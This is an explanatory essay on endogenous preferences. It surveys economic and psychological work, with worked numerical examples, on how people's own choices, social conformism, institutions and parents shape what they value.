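# Endogenous preferences: how institutions, social pressure and moral argument change what people value

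## What it means for a preference to be endogenous

An endogenous preference is one that the social or economic process under study has produced or changed. Economists call something endogenous when their theory has to explain it, and exogenous when the theory takes it as given. Most economic theory treats what people want as exogenous. A standard account of a labour market takes workers' liking for money and dislike of effort as given, and works out the wages and hours that follow. An account with endogenous preferences also considers how years of a certain kind of work may change how much workers care about money, effort or one another.

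The idea is older than the term. Despite their disagreements, Adam Smith, Edmund Burke, Karl Marx, John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek all thought that markets shape the people who live by them. The economist Samuel Bowles makes this point in his survey *Endogenous Preferences* (1998). He complains that writers in this tradition seldom explained how the shaping happens, and proposes several mechanisms. He also explains why this matters for policy. If a policy changes what people want, a forecast that holds their wants constant may fail. The policy is also harder to judge, because people may rank its results differently before and after it.

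### Preferences, beliefs and values

A preference is a ranking of options that, together with a person's beliefs and constraints, explains what the person chooses. Beliefs are what the person takes to be true. Constraints are whatever limits the options, such as income, prices, time, skill or the law. Bowles uses aspirin to show why a preference explains little without the other two. He takes the tablet because he dislikes pain, but also because he believes that aspirin relieves pain and that the tablet in his hand is aspirin. If he stopped believing either of these things, he would not take it, even though he would dislike pain just as much.

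Philosophers usually describe a preference as a particular agent's comparative evaluation, which is the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). "Ann prefers tea to coffee" describes how Ann ranks the two drinks, without implying that tea is better. Economists can represent Ann's ranking of a finite list of options by a utility function *u* if she can compare every pair and her comparisons are consistent, meaning that whenever she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C. The function gives each option a number, with *u*(A) ≥ *u*(B) exactly when she ranks A at least as high as B.

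People want some things for their own sake and others as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) similarly divides value into intrinsic value, which a thing has "in itself", and extrinsic value, which is all other value. The distinction matters when preferences change. Suppose someone offers you one of two lottery tickets and you do not care which. You then learn that the left-hand ticket has won. You now strongly prefer it, but only because you know more; you wanted the winning ticket all along. In *Preference Change*, the philosophers Strohmaier and Messerli call this a change in a derived preference, and reserve "fundamental" for preferences that rest on no others. A preference can be both at once. A citizen may want democracy for its own sake and also because she thinks it keeps corruption down. Disproving the point about corruption would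 then remove only part of her support.

A value is a lasting preference or standard that a person applies across many situations and regards as a reason for acting. A preference for strawberry over chocolate ice cream can last a lifetime without becoming a value, since hardly anyone uses it to decide how to live. Honesty is a value for someone who tells the truth on tax forms as well as to friends, and who would cite honesty as the reason.

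Values also differ in strength of commitment, which is how firmly a person holds them. It has two measures: how much the person will give up for a value, and how well the value holds up against contrary evidence. A value can be strong on one measure and weak on the other. A man might lose a well-paid job rather than work on the Sabbath, but then give up the observance after one long conversation with a friend.

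### The assumption of fixed preferences

In 1651 Thomas Hobbes asked his readers to "consider men as if but even now sprung out of the earth", full-grown like mushrooms and with no obligations to each other. This starting point helped him examine how one person could acquire the right to rule another. Bowles uses the image to illustrate a much wider habit. Economists also begin with adults whose wants are already complete, and do not ask where those wants came from.

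Bowles lists several good reasons economists had for assuming that preferences are fixed. The assumption gives them a common, minimal framework for very different problems. It fits a healthy suspicion of governments that want to engineer their citizens' minds. It reflects how little anyone knows about how preferences form. It also keeps theorists who cannot explain a change in behaviour from simply claiming that tastes must have changed. Bowles accepts all of these reasons and denies only that the assumption is realistic.

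George Stigler and Gary Becker, economists at the University of Chicago, took the last of these reasons furthest. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people. They wrote that one does not argue about tastes for the same reason that one does not argue about the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. When behaviour changes, they argued, economists should keep looking for a change in prices, incomes, skills or information rather than attribute it to a change in tastes.

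In Stigler and Becker's proposal, a household gets utility from what they call commodities, rather than from the goods it buys, as in the usual theory. Commodities are more basic things that the household produces from goods, time, skill and knowledge. In this theory, people want a fashionable coat only for the social distinction it helps produce. Each commodity has an implicit price, which is the household's cost of producing one more unit.

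Advertising illustrates the method. If a product costs *p* and a household believes that each unit yields an amount *g* of the commodity, the implicit price of the commodity is *p*/*g*. Suppose a coat costs 100 and its buyer thinks it yields 2 units of distinction, so each unit of distinction costs 50. An advertising campaign then persuades the buyer that the coat yields 4 units. The implicit price falls to 25, and the buyer wants more coats even though their taste for distinction hasn't changed. The argument holds whether or not the buyer's belief is true.

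Stigler and Becker treat custom in a similar way. Deciding afresh each time takes effort, so relying on habit is often worthwhile. When a society changes permanently, the young adapt faster than the old. Stigler and Becker argue that both may have the same preferences, but the old have spent decades acquiring knowledge that fits the former way of life and have few years left to benefit from learning another. The usual explanation is instead that the young are more easily attracted to novelty. Stigler and Becker explain a growing love of music along the same lines, by a stock of listening skill they call consumption capital.

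Stigler and Becker acknowledge that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by the explanations it yields. It is good advice for researchers, who should consider other explanations before concluding that tastes changed. But it is much less secure as a description of people, because skill and knowledge are hard to measure, and a determined theorist can nearly always suppose some unobserved change in them and keep tastes constant. Strohmaier and Messerli make the essential objection that finding a model with stable preferences for some behaviour does not oblige anyone to accept that model as the explanation.

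Some direct evidence counts against the claim that people have similar tastes. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), a discussion paper named after Stigler and Becker's article, describes a field experiment on risk-taking, competitiveness and confidence in which researchers randomly altered participants' opportunities. They found considerable differences between individuals at a given time. Stigler and Becker could reply that the participants arrived with different histories and so with different skills. That may be right, but they could give the same reply whatever the experiment found.

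### Bowles's definition and his test

Bowles defines preferences as "reasons for behavior", meaning the attributes of individuals that, along with their beliefs and capacities, account for what they do in a given situation. These include tastes, but also moral commitments, habits, addictions, emotional reactions such as disgust, and the way a person interprets the situation. Bowles concedes that "preferences" is a rather narrow word for this mix, but keeps it because the alternatives are clumsy.

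This definition is so broad that, without a restriction, every change in behaviour would count as a change in preference. If a city starts fining litterers and the litter disappears, the residents may be just as careless as before. Bowles therefore requires that a changed preference explain behaviour in situations other than the one that produced it. The residents' preferences would count as changed if they also stopped dropping litter on holiday, in a town with no fines. He calls it internalisation when people first adopt a behaviour because of their circumstances and then develop a motive for it that persists without those circumstances.

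One study Bowles cites is the kind that could help show that preferences are endogenous. Robert Karasek followed Swedish workers from 1968 to 1974, while many employers were redesigning jobs, and found that people whose work became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics. Employers don't supervise workers' evenings at home, so workplace incentives cannot directly explain how workers spend them.

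The test has two weaknesses. First, people carry beliefs and skills from one place to another as well as preferences, so behaviour that persists in a new setting rules out the old incentives as the explanation but does not show that preferences changed. Second, the test fits poorly with Bowles's decision to count how a person construes a situation among their preferences. A market may lead people to see a choice as a business matter, and the effect may vanish when they leave the market. Bowles suggests that choices made under such a framing could persist after it is gone, through familiarity or the wish to keep one's attitudes consistent with one's conduct, but he adds that he knows of no evidence of this. It seems safer to treat framing as a separate explanation, and to speak of a new value only when something durable has changed.

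### A villager who stops sharing food

Suppose a man grows up in a farming village where households share food with their neighbours in lean months. He moves to a town and takes a factory job, and a year later he no longer shares. There are at least four possible explanations, and only one of them, that the town has made him selfish, involves a change in what he values.

A small model keeps them apart. Suppose the man shares whenever

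*pR* + *sv* ≥ *c*.

Here *c* is the cost to him of parting with the food, *R* is the value to him of a returned favour, and *p* is the probability he assigns to getting one. The weight *v* is how much he values his neighbours being fed for its own sake, and *s* is 1 if he sees the food as the kind of thing people share and 0 if he sees it as purely his own. The numbers below are invented, and *c* is always 6.

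| Explanation | What changes | Left-hand side | Does he share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life in the village | nothing yet | 0.5 × 8 + 4 = 8 | yes |
| New incentives | *R* falls from 8 to 2 | 0.5 × 2 + 4 = 5 | no |
| New information | *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | 0.2 × 8 + 4 = 5.6 | no |
| New framing | *s* falls from 1 to 0 | 0.5 × 8 + 0 = 4 | no |
| New value | *v* falls from 4 to 1 | 0.5 × 8 + 1 = 5 | no |

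Any of the four changes is enough to stop the sharing, so someone who sees only that it stopped cannot tell which change occurred.

If incentives are responsible, the man stopped sharing because a regular wage and a shop on the corner have made his neighbours' help nearly worthless to him. We can test this by watching what he does when that help matters again. If the factory closed for a season and the workers had to rely on each other, a man who had only responded to incentives would start sharing again at once.

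If new information explains the change, he has learned something, perhaps from fellow migrants who told him that most households never return a favour. He would keep that belief after returning home, so Bowles's test alone would not distinguish it from a new value. Showing him better evidence would. If only his belief has changed, he should share again once he sees a trustworthy record in which half the favours are repaid.

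Suppose a man shared his grain in the village, where it came from family land and everyone had some claim on it, but in town he keeps the bread he buys with his wages. If the move changed only how he frames the situation, not his preferences, he may still readily share a sack of grain from the family field in the same week that he keeps his bread. Catherine Andre and Jean-Philippe Platteau found something close to this in Rwanda, in research that Bowles describes. Custom obliged landholders to redistribute some of their inherited land to relatives who were short of land, but not land they had bought. The same owner could therefore be generous with one field and not with another. Bowles reads such cases as evidence that markets bring out self-regarding responses people already had, without making them more selfish at heart.

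The remaining possibility is that what the man values has changed. He would then withhold food even when favours are worth having, he knows that people return them, and the grain comes from the family field. A more direct test is how much of that grain he will give to a hungry stranger who can never repay him. *R* is then zero, so how much he gives depends only on *v*. In the model, he would once have accepted a cost of up to 4 and will now accept only 1. This is the first measure of strength of commitment, namely the cost a person will accept for a value when there is no prospect of repayment.

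### Why choices seldom settle the matter

In practice, observers can rarely restore one condition at a time. The man's wages, acquaintances, food and opinions all changed in the same month, and he may have stopped sharing for several reasons. Even after a careful series of trials, a follower of Stigler and Becker could say that he finds sharing harder than before because he is out of practice at village life and no longer knows who is owed what. In the model, that would be a rise in *c* that looks like a fall in *v*.

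In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not go that far, and the villager's case suggests one reason. If preferences are defined only by choices, there is nothing more to ask about what he prefers once his choices are recorded. Some wants also never lead to a choice. The encyclopedia gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango when she has none and is not trying to get one. Researchers who want to know whether a value has changed therefore need more than a record of choices. They can observe the same people in several settings, measure beliefs separately, and ask people for their reasons, though people do not always know their reasons or want to give them.

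One question is what causes people's values to change. Possible causes include a person's own earlier choices, parents and peers, the institutions people work under, rewards and fines, and social pressure. Another question is whether evidence or argument about what is good can change what someone values for its own sake.

The second question is easy to confuse with the first, because information can change a person without giving them a reason to change. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a sociable man who loses his taste for company after a letter tells him that someone he loved has died. The letter caused the change but gave him no reason to think less of parties. An argument that persuaded him that his social life was shallow would give him such a reason, if arguments can do that. On the traditional reading of the Latin phrase in Stigler and Becker's title, they can't, because rational persuasion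 can't resolve a dispute that has come down to tastes. On that view, final values never change in response to evidence, and arguments can at most show people better means to ends they already have.

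## How a person's own choices change later preferences

People often want something more because they have chosen it before. Someone who has smoked for a year craves cigarettes that once made them cough, and someone who helped at a shelter one Saturday may want to return the next. Economists have built several models of this effect, which differ in whether the person's values change or only their skills, circumstances or opinion of themselves.

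### Consumption capital

Stigler and Becker explained a growing love of music by a stock of listening skill. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turned that idea into a full model of habit. They use the word "addiction" very broadly, for work, television and religion as well as cocaine. In the model, a person's utility at any moment is *u*(*y*, *c*, *S*), where *c* is present consumption of the habit-forming good, *y* is consumption of everything else, and *S* is the stock of consumption capital that past use has left behind. The stock changes according to

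d*S*/d*t* = *c* − δ*S*.

Present use adds to the stock, and a fraction δ of the stock fades in each unit of time. The full equation has another term for money the person spends to change how fast the stock fades. A habit is harmful if a larger stock lowers the person's utility or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them.

Past use does not automatically increase present use. A larger stock may make the next cigarette more attractive, but it can also increase the future harm from smoking it. Let *m* be the amount by which an extra unit of stock raises the marginal utility of consumption, and *n* the rate at which further additions to the stock become less valuable, or more harmful, as the stock grows. If σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, past use raises present use only when

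(σ + 2δ)*m* > *n*.

The condition is easier to meet for people who care little about the future, and for habits whose effects fade quickly.

A three-period example shows the mechanism. Suppose that a smoker's stock in each period is whatever she smoked in the period before, and that her utility in each period, after paying for the cigarettes, is

4*c* − ½*c*² + ½*cS* − 4*S*.

The first two terms represent the ordinary pleasure of smoking, which declines as she smokes more. The third makes smoking more attractive to someone who has smoked before, and the fourth represents the damage to her health. The numbers are invented, and she gives all three periods equal weight.

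In the last period, she has no future health to protect. One more unit of smoking adds 4 − *c*₃ + ½*c*₂ to her utility, and she smokes until this reaches zero, so *c*₃ = 4 + ½*c*₂. In the second period, one more unit also harms her later health, which lowers her utility by 4, and makes her later smoking more enjoyable, which raises it by ½*c*₃. Setting the total to zero gives *c*₂ = ½*c*₁ + ½*c*₃. If she has never smoked before, the same reasoning gives *c*₁ = ½*c*₂ in the first period. Together, these equations imply that she smokes 2 units, then 4, then 6. Her utility falls from 6 to 4 to 2, but no other plan would give her a higher total.

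| Smoker | Starting stock | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ignores the future | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Looks ahead, after a stressful year | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |

Part of the increase in the first row occurs because she has less future to protect as the end approaches. Becker and Murphy likewise argue that old people can be rationally short-sighted. The third row isolates the effect of the stock. This smoker has the same utility function as the first, but a stressful year has left her with a stock of 2, and she smokes more in every period.

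When past use increases the desire for current use strongly enough, the model has a tipping point. Below a certain stock of past consumption, consumption falls to zero, and above it, consumption keeps growing or settles at a high level. A temporary event can therefore create a permanent habit. Becker and Murphy cite soldiers who took up heroin or heavy drinking under the stress of fighting in Vietnam, though they note that most veterans gave up drugs after coming home.

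### Taste without a change of values

The smoker's ranking of cigarettes against other goods shifts as her stock of past consumption grows, but the function *u* that produces those rankings stays the same. One could therefore object that her underlying preferences have not changed. Becker and Murphy would agree, since they set out to explain addiction with "stable preferences". But they deny that their account differs only verbally from one in which preferences change. In several rival theories, an addicted and an unaddicted personality fight for control of the same person. Becker and Murphy's smoker instead follows a single plan, so what she expects to happen next year affects what she smokes today. They predict that she will cut down now if she learns that cigarettes will cost more next year.

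*Is Addiction "Rational"?* tests this prediction with American state cigarette taxes that had passed but not yet taken effect. The paper shows that earlier evidence for the prediction was very fragile, but it also finds that smoking fell once a future increase was announced. This drop is good evidence that smokers look ahead, but weaker evidence that their preferences are stable, because a smoker who expected her values to change, and disliked the prospect, might also cut down early.

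A better test is whether the earlier and later person disagree. Because the smoker in the example follows a consistent plan, she will never think that she used to want the wrong things. She may regret the stressful year, but she would judge any given future by the same standard before and after it. This account seems right for a growing taste for opera but wrong for a religious conversion, even though Becker and Murphy list religion among their addictions. A convert usually thinks that she used to care about the wrong things, not that she has simply built up the skill of enjoying worship, and her former self might have been appalled by her.

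Consumption capital therefore explains how tastes can change without values changing. Its defenders can always add more stocks to the utility function *u* until it fits the convert too, just as defenders of Stigler and Becker's thesis can.

### Choosing a worldview

In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) allow a person's earlier and later judgments to differ. In their theory, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. Someone considering a new worldview judges the life it would lead to partly by her present worldview and partly by the new one. Her "mindset flexibility" determines how much weight each gets.

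Suppose a lawyer can work late or go home, and can judge her life by ambition or by family. The numbers, again invented, are her satisfaction with each action under each worldview.

| Worldview | Working late | Going home |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 8 | 2 |
| Family | 1 | 10 |

She picks the worldview *w*′ for the next period that maximises

(1 − λ)*U*(*w*′, *a*′) + λ*U*(*w*, *a*′).

Here *w* is her present worldview and *a*′ is what she would do if she held *w*′. The weight λ is how much her present worldview counts, so a low λ means high flexibility. Suppose she is wholly ambitious. If she stays so, she will work late and get 8. If she adopts the family worldview, she will go home, which is worth 10 under that worldview and 2 under her present one, for a weighted total of 10 − 8λ. She converts if λ is below ¼, so a less flexible lawyer with the same opportunities may stay ambitious.

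A person can also hold a mixture of worldviews. Suppose λ is ½ and the lawyer's outlook is 70% ambition and 30% family. Today she still prefers working late, by 5.9 to 4.4. But as a choice for tomorrow, the family worldview scores 7.2 and ambition only 6.95, so she will switch to family. A colleague who starts at 80% ambition will instead become wholly ambitious, so two people with similar values can end up with opposite ones. Bernheim and colleagues prove that a threshold between these outcomes exists whenever, as here, the two worldviews favour different actions and each action is more satisfying under the worldview that favours it than under the other.

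They also show how conversion can be gradual. Suppose a perfectionist would get more satisfaction from an easy-going worldview whatever she did, but that worldview would lead her to go home early, which she now thinks shameful. She may still relax a little, because she would then enjoy the same long hours more. She does not adopt the most relaxed outlook that would still keep her working late, because she foresees what a person with that outlook would choose next. Once she has relaxed a little, though, going home seems less shameful, and she relaxes a little further. Her conduct changes only at the last step, so an observer who watched only her behaviour would see a sudden conversion after years of apparent constancy.

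Unlike the smoker, the lawyer would rank the same two futures in opposite orders before and after her conversion. Her values change in an ordinary sense, even though λ and the numbers in the table stay fixed. The word "chosen" is the weak point, because few people can decide to find their career unimportant, although they can choose friends and routines that may have that effect. The lawyer converts because she would be more satisfied afterwards, but that is not evidence that family matters more than work.

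### Learning what one values from what one has done

In *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011), Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole start from the observation that people are unsure of their own values. People remember what they did better than what they felt at the time, so they treat their past actions as evidence about themselves.

A woman may not know whether she cares a great deal about strangers, a value of 10, or only a little, a value of 2. If she thinks the two equally likely, her estimate is 6, and she would not give up an afternoon she values at 7 to help them. Suppose people who care a great deal volunteer on a cold Saturday 80% of the time, and people who care little do so 20% of the time. If she recalls volunteering, the probability that she cares a great deal rises to 80%, and her estimate rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, so she now gives up the afternoon. If she had stayed in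 bed that Saturday, her estimate would have fallen to 3.6.

This gives people a reason to invest in their identity. If the woman likes to think of herself as caring, she may volunteer partly to have the memory, even when volunteering that Saturday is not otherwise worth it to her. Bénabou and Tirole treat beliefs about oneself as assets for this reason. Someone who has put twenty years into a faith or a career gains more from believing that it matters to her, so she has more reason to keep proving that it does, and her commitment can escalate. This self-persuasion is limited, because if she knows that she would have volunteered just to feel caring, the memory is weaker evidence that she is.

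On the cold Saturday, the woman's belief about her values changed, but the values themselves did not. If she later learned that a friend had tricked her into going, or that the shelter had paid everyone, her memory of that day would be poor evidence that she cared, and she should become less willing to give up the next afternoon. If she had internalised the value instead, she would still hold it after learning this.

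People may also adjust their other beliefs to suit what they have done. Psychologists call the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs or attitudes cognitive dissonance, a term from Leon Festinger's work in the 1950s. Yang (2025), in *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance*, models a person as two selves who choose one after the other. The person distorts her beliefs between the two choices to feel less discomfort about the first. A man who paid too much for a car might persuade himself that it is unusually reliable, and then buy the same make again. His first purchase affects the second by changing his beliefs about the car, while what he wants from a car stays the same.

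### Do people come to like what they chose?

Psychologists have tested the effect of choice on preferences since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment. Participants rate or rank a set of goods, choose between two that they placed close together, and then rate or rank the set again. On average, the chosen item rises and the rejected item falls. For fifty years, most psychologists read this "spread" as evidence that people change their attitudes to justify their choices.

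Chen and Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the same spread would appear even if nobody's preferences changed, because a ranking measures preferences imperfectly and a choice gives further evidence about them. Suppose everyone ranks print A two places above print B, and the true gap also averages two places. Three quarters of them really prefer A by three places and choose it, while the other quarter really prefer B by one place and choose that. Everyone then ranks the prints again, this time accurately. Among those who chose A, its lead grows from two places to three. Among those who chose B, it goes from two places behind to one ahead. The chosen print gains an average of 1.5 places on the rejected one, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

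The same mistake can occur without any ratings at the end. In an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom, four-year-olds chose between two stickers they had seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third. They picked the rejected one only 37% of the time, compared with 53% among children who had made no first choice. This gap could appear even if the first choice did not make the rejected sticker less appealing. If a child already preferred the chosen sticker (A) to the rejected one (B), only three rankings that include the third sticker (C) are possible: ABC, ACB and CAB. B ranks above C in only one of them, so children with fixed preferences should pick the rejected sticker about a third of the time.

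Chen and Risen then ran two experiments to separate the effect of choosing from what the choice reveals about existing preferences. Students ranked fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose after it, when the choice could no longer affect the ranking. In the first experiment, with 80 students, the spread was 2.20 places for those who chose first and 1.75 for those who chose later, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second, 100 students were told they would definitely receive the print they picked. The spreads were 1.94 and 0.94, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). The artefact therefore accounted for about four fifths of the apparent effect in the first experiment and half in the second, and it remained unclear whether choosing itself had any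 effect.

Later researchers designed studies that avoided the problem. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, participants rated holiday destinations before and after a blind choice, which their existing preferences could not guide, and their ratings still shifted. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that had removed the artefact, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was two fifths of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and there was no sign that journals had published only positive results. I think this settles the narrow point that choosing changes how people rate things.

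The change can also last. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people still rated their chosen holiday destinations more highly three years later, but only if they had made the choice themselves.

Two explanations of the effect remain open. People may revalue the options after choosing, to reduce dissonance, or they may revalue them while deciding, because comparing the options closely draws their attention to features they had missed. In the second case, they have learned something about the options, and their underlying wants may not have changed. In either case, what changes is a preference for one print over another, which is not a value.

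### Do people come to believe what they argued for?

Induced-compliance experiments bear more directly on values because they concern opinions that people care about. Participants write an essay against their own view. Some are told they can refuse, and others are simply told to write it. Dissonance theory predicts that the first group will change their attitudes more because they cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote. Bénabou and Tirole's account suggests the same result, but because people can learn more about themselves from an act they could have refused.

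Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They modelled their study on a 1983 experiment that had ten people in each group and reported a very large effect, *d* = 2.40. Earlier meta-analyses of the method had put the typical effect at 0.81 or 0.51. The new study recruited 4,898 students and kept 3,822 for the main analysis. Most of the students who argued against their own view wrote in favour of higher tuition fees, while a comparison group suggested other university policies worth examining. All the scales below run from 1 to 9, and a higher attitude score means more support for the unpopular policy.

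| Group | Felt free to refuse | Attitude afterwards | Change in attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing essay, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Opposing essay, instructed | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Neutral essay, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Students who could refuse felt freer, but this made no difference to their attitudes afterwards (*d* = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). Students who freely wrote an essay arguing against their own view ended up more favourable to the policy than those who wrote a neutral essay. The effect was small (*d* = 0.26), and their average of 2.60 out of 9 still meant firm opposition.

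The results fit dissonance theory only partly. Students who argued against their own view reported more discomfort and conflict, as the theory predicts. But among those who were free to refuse, the ones who felt most uncomfortable ended up less favourable to the policy, whereas the theory predicts that they would become more favourable to relieve their discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to test the role of emotion. They also cannot rule out the simpler possibility that students who spent five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees found some of them fairly convincing. If so, the arguments changed the students' attitudes, and whether they had chosen to write hardly mattered.

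Typing for five minutes also takes a student very little effort, whereas people's strongest commitments often follow years of sacrifice. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, considers evidence from outside the laboratory, including studies of military conscription and fraternity hazing. The hazing studies have the problem Chen and Risen identified, because students who put up with a brutal initiation probably wanted to join more than those who walked away. The conscription studies largely avoid that problem because the state decides who serves, but for the same reason they can show only the effect of serving, not the effect of choosing to serve.

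## How values spread through families and institutions

People pick up many of their values from parents, teachers and friends, usually without trying to, before they make any important choices of their own. Bowles compares this to acquiring an accent. He cites the linguist William Labov, who studied changing speech in Philadelphia and concluded that people pick up their way of talking from friends and competitors, not from schoolteachers or radio announcers.

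If people acquire values this way, a value can spread for reasons that have little to do with how well it serves the people who hold it. It may spread because it is already common, because its holders run the schools, or because parents who hold it put more effort into raising their children.

### Copying what pays and copying what is common

In Bowles's model, everyone in a large population has one of two traits, *x* or *y*, and *p* is the share with *x*. People meet in pairs, and each person's gain depends on both partners' traits. The average gain, or payoff, is *b_x* for people with *x* and *b_y* for people with *y*. A new generation then copies its traits from the old one.

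Young people are more likely to copy a trait that pays well. They are also subject to conformist transmission, which is the tendency to copy a trait because it is common, whatever it pays. Each person with *x* leaves *r_x* copies of that trait in the next generation, and each person with *y* leaves *r_y*:

*r_x* = ασ(*p* − *k*) + (1 − α)(*b_x* − *b_y*) + 1

*r_y* = ασ(*k* − *p*) + (1 − α)(*b_y* − *b_x*) + 1.

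The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how much conformism matters relative to payoffs. Conformism has a strength σ and a neutral point *k*. Conformism favours *x* when *p* is above *k* and *y* when *p* is below *k*.

The shares stop changing when *r_x* equals *r_y*, which Bowles calls a cultural equilibrium. Setting the two equations equal and rearranging gives

ασ(*p* − *k*)/(1 − α) = *b_y* − *b_x*.

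The left-hand side is how much conformism favors *x*, and the right-hand side is the payoff advantage of *y*. Unless *p* equals *k*, the two traits have different payoffs in equilibrium. The trait with the lower payoff survives because conformism makes up the difference.

Suppose *x* is a habit of sharing and *y* a habit of grabbing, and that pairs of people come across food worth 1.2. Two sharers split it and get 0.6 each. A grabber who meets a sharer takes it all. Two grabbers fight, and each ends up 0.4 worse off on average. If a fraction *p* of people are sharers and people meet at random, sharers earn 0.6*p* on average and grabbers earn 1.2*p* − 0.4(1 − *p*), so the advantage of grabbing is *p* − 0.4. These numbers are invented, but grabbing commonly has the greatest advantage where there are many sharers to take from.

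If people copied only whichever behavior earned more, 40% of them would share in equilibrium, and everyone would earn 0.24. When α and σ are both 0.5 and *k* is 0.2, the condition becomes 0.5(*p* − 0.2) = *p* − 0.4, so *p* is 0.6. In this case 60% of people share, even though sharers earn only 0.36 and grabbers earn 0.56.

This equilibrium is also stable. If the proportion of sharers rose to 0.7, the advantage of grabbing would be 0.3 and the boost to sharing from conformism only 0.25, so sharing would decline again. If the proportion fell to 0.5, the advantage would be 0.1 and the boost 0.15, so sharing would recover.

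Sharers earn less than grabbers in this equilibrium, but both earn more than the 0.24 they would get if everyone copied only the trait that earned more. Conformism can also preserve a habit that hurts everyone. If the neutral point were 0.5, so that people favoured whichever trait most others had, only 30% would share. Most people would keep grabbing even though sharers would earn 0.18 and grabbers 0.08.

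Conformism can still make sense for an individual, because finding out what works best takes time and effort. Bowles cites work by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, pioneers of the mathematical study of cultural evolution, showing that under quite general conditions, people who sometimes copy others do better than people who always investigate for themselves.

### Three ways an institution can change the result

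Bowles argues that institutions affect values by changing who meets whom, what each trait pays, and who serves as a model for others.

Suppose a change in the law adds 0.1 to the advantage of grabbing, which becomes *p* − 0.3. The share of sharers then falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Without conformism, it would fall only from 0.4 to 0.3. Conformism amplifies the effect because fewer people copy sharing as it becomes less common, which reduces the number of sharers further. In this example, conformism multiplies the effect of a change in payoffs by 1/(1 − ασ/(1 − α)), which is 2.

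The full effect takes many generations. In the first generation after the reform, the share of sharers falls only from 0.60 to about 0.58.

Housing, schools and clubs affect who meets whom. If a tenth of people's meetings are always with their own kind and the rest are random, sharers lose less to grabbers, and grabbers fight each other more often. The proportion of sharers then rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

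Institutions also influence whom the young look up to. If sharers held most of the teaching jobs, sharing might seem normal to children even if few adults shared. If this lowered the neutral point from 0.2 to 0.1, the share of sharers would rise to 0.7.

| Institutional change | Sharers, with conformism | Sharers, without conformism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Grabbing pays 0.1 more | 0.40 | 0.30 |
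| A tenth of meetings are with one's own kind | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Neutral point falls to 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Bowles quotes Erich Fromm and Michael Maccoby, who studied a Mexican village and concluded that when an economy changes, people whose character suited the old one badly may prosper in the new one and become leaders. They then gain power over laws and schools, and so over what the next generation learns.

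If conformism is strong enough, there is a tipping point. Suppose α is 0.75 and *k* is 0.5, with everything else as in the original example. The two sides of the condition are now equal at *p* = 0.7, but this equilibrium is unstable. A population that starts with 71% sharers will end up with only sharers, and one that starts with 69% will end up with none. A temporary campaign could therefore change a society's values permanently, while a larger, permanent reform in another society might not change its values at all.

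The main difficulty in applying the model is measuring conformism. When a trait persists even though it seems to leave people worse off, people may be copying it because it is common, but it may also bring benefits that the observer has missed. Laboratory studies of conformity only partly help, because people can go along with a group in public without adopting its values.

### Parents who try to pass on their values

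Parents often try to influence their children's values. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) builds a model around these efforts, whereas in Bowles's model no one tries to influence anyone else.

Each parent in this model has one child, who is born without values. Let *q* be the share of adults with trait A, while the rest have trait B. A parent with A passes it on to her child with probability τ_A. If she fails, the child copies a randomly chosen adult, who has A with probability *q*. Families with B work the same way, with parents passing on B with probability τ_B.

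| Parent's trait | Child acquires A | Child acquires B |
|---|---|---|
| A | τ_A + (1 − τ_A)*q* | (1 − τ_A)(1 − *q*) |
| B | (1 − τ_B)*q* | τ_B + (1 − τ_B)(1 − *q*) |

Suppose a minority with a population share of 0.2 holds trait A. Minority parents succeed in passing on their trait half the time, majority parents succeed a tenth of the time, and children whose parents fail copy a random member of the population. A minority child then acquires A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and a majority child with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The share of A in the next generation is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.264.

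In general, the share changes from one generation to the next by

*q*(1 − *q*)(τ_A − τ_B),

which is 0.064 in this case. If the success rates never changed, A would keep growing until B had almost disappeared. The two traits can last side by side only because parents adjust their efforts.

Parents in this model care about their children but judge their children's lives by the parents' own preferences. Bisin and Verdier call this "imperfect empathy". A devout mother may know that her son enjoys spending Sundays at football matches and still think he is wasting them. Parents therefore always prefer a child who shares their values.

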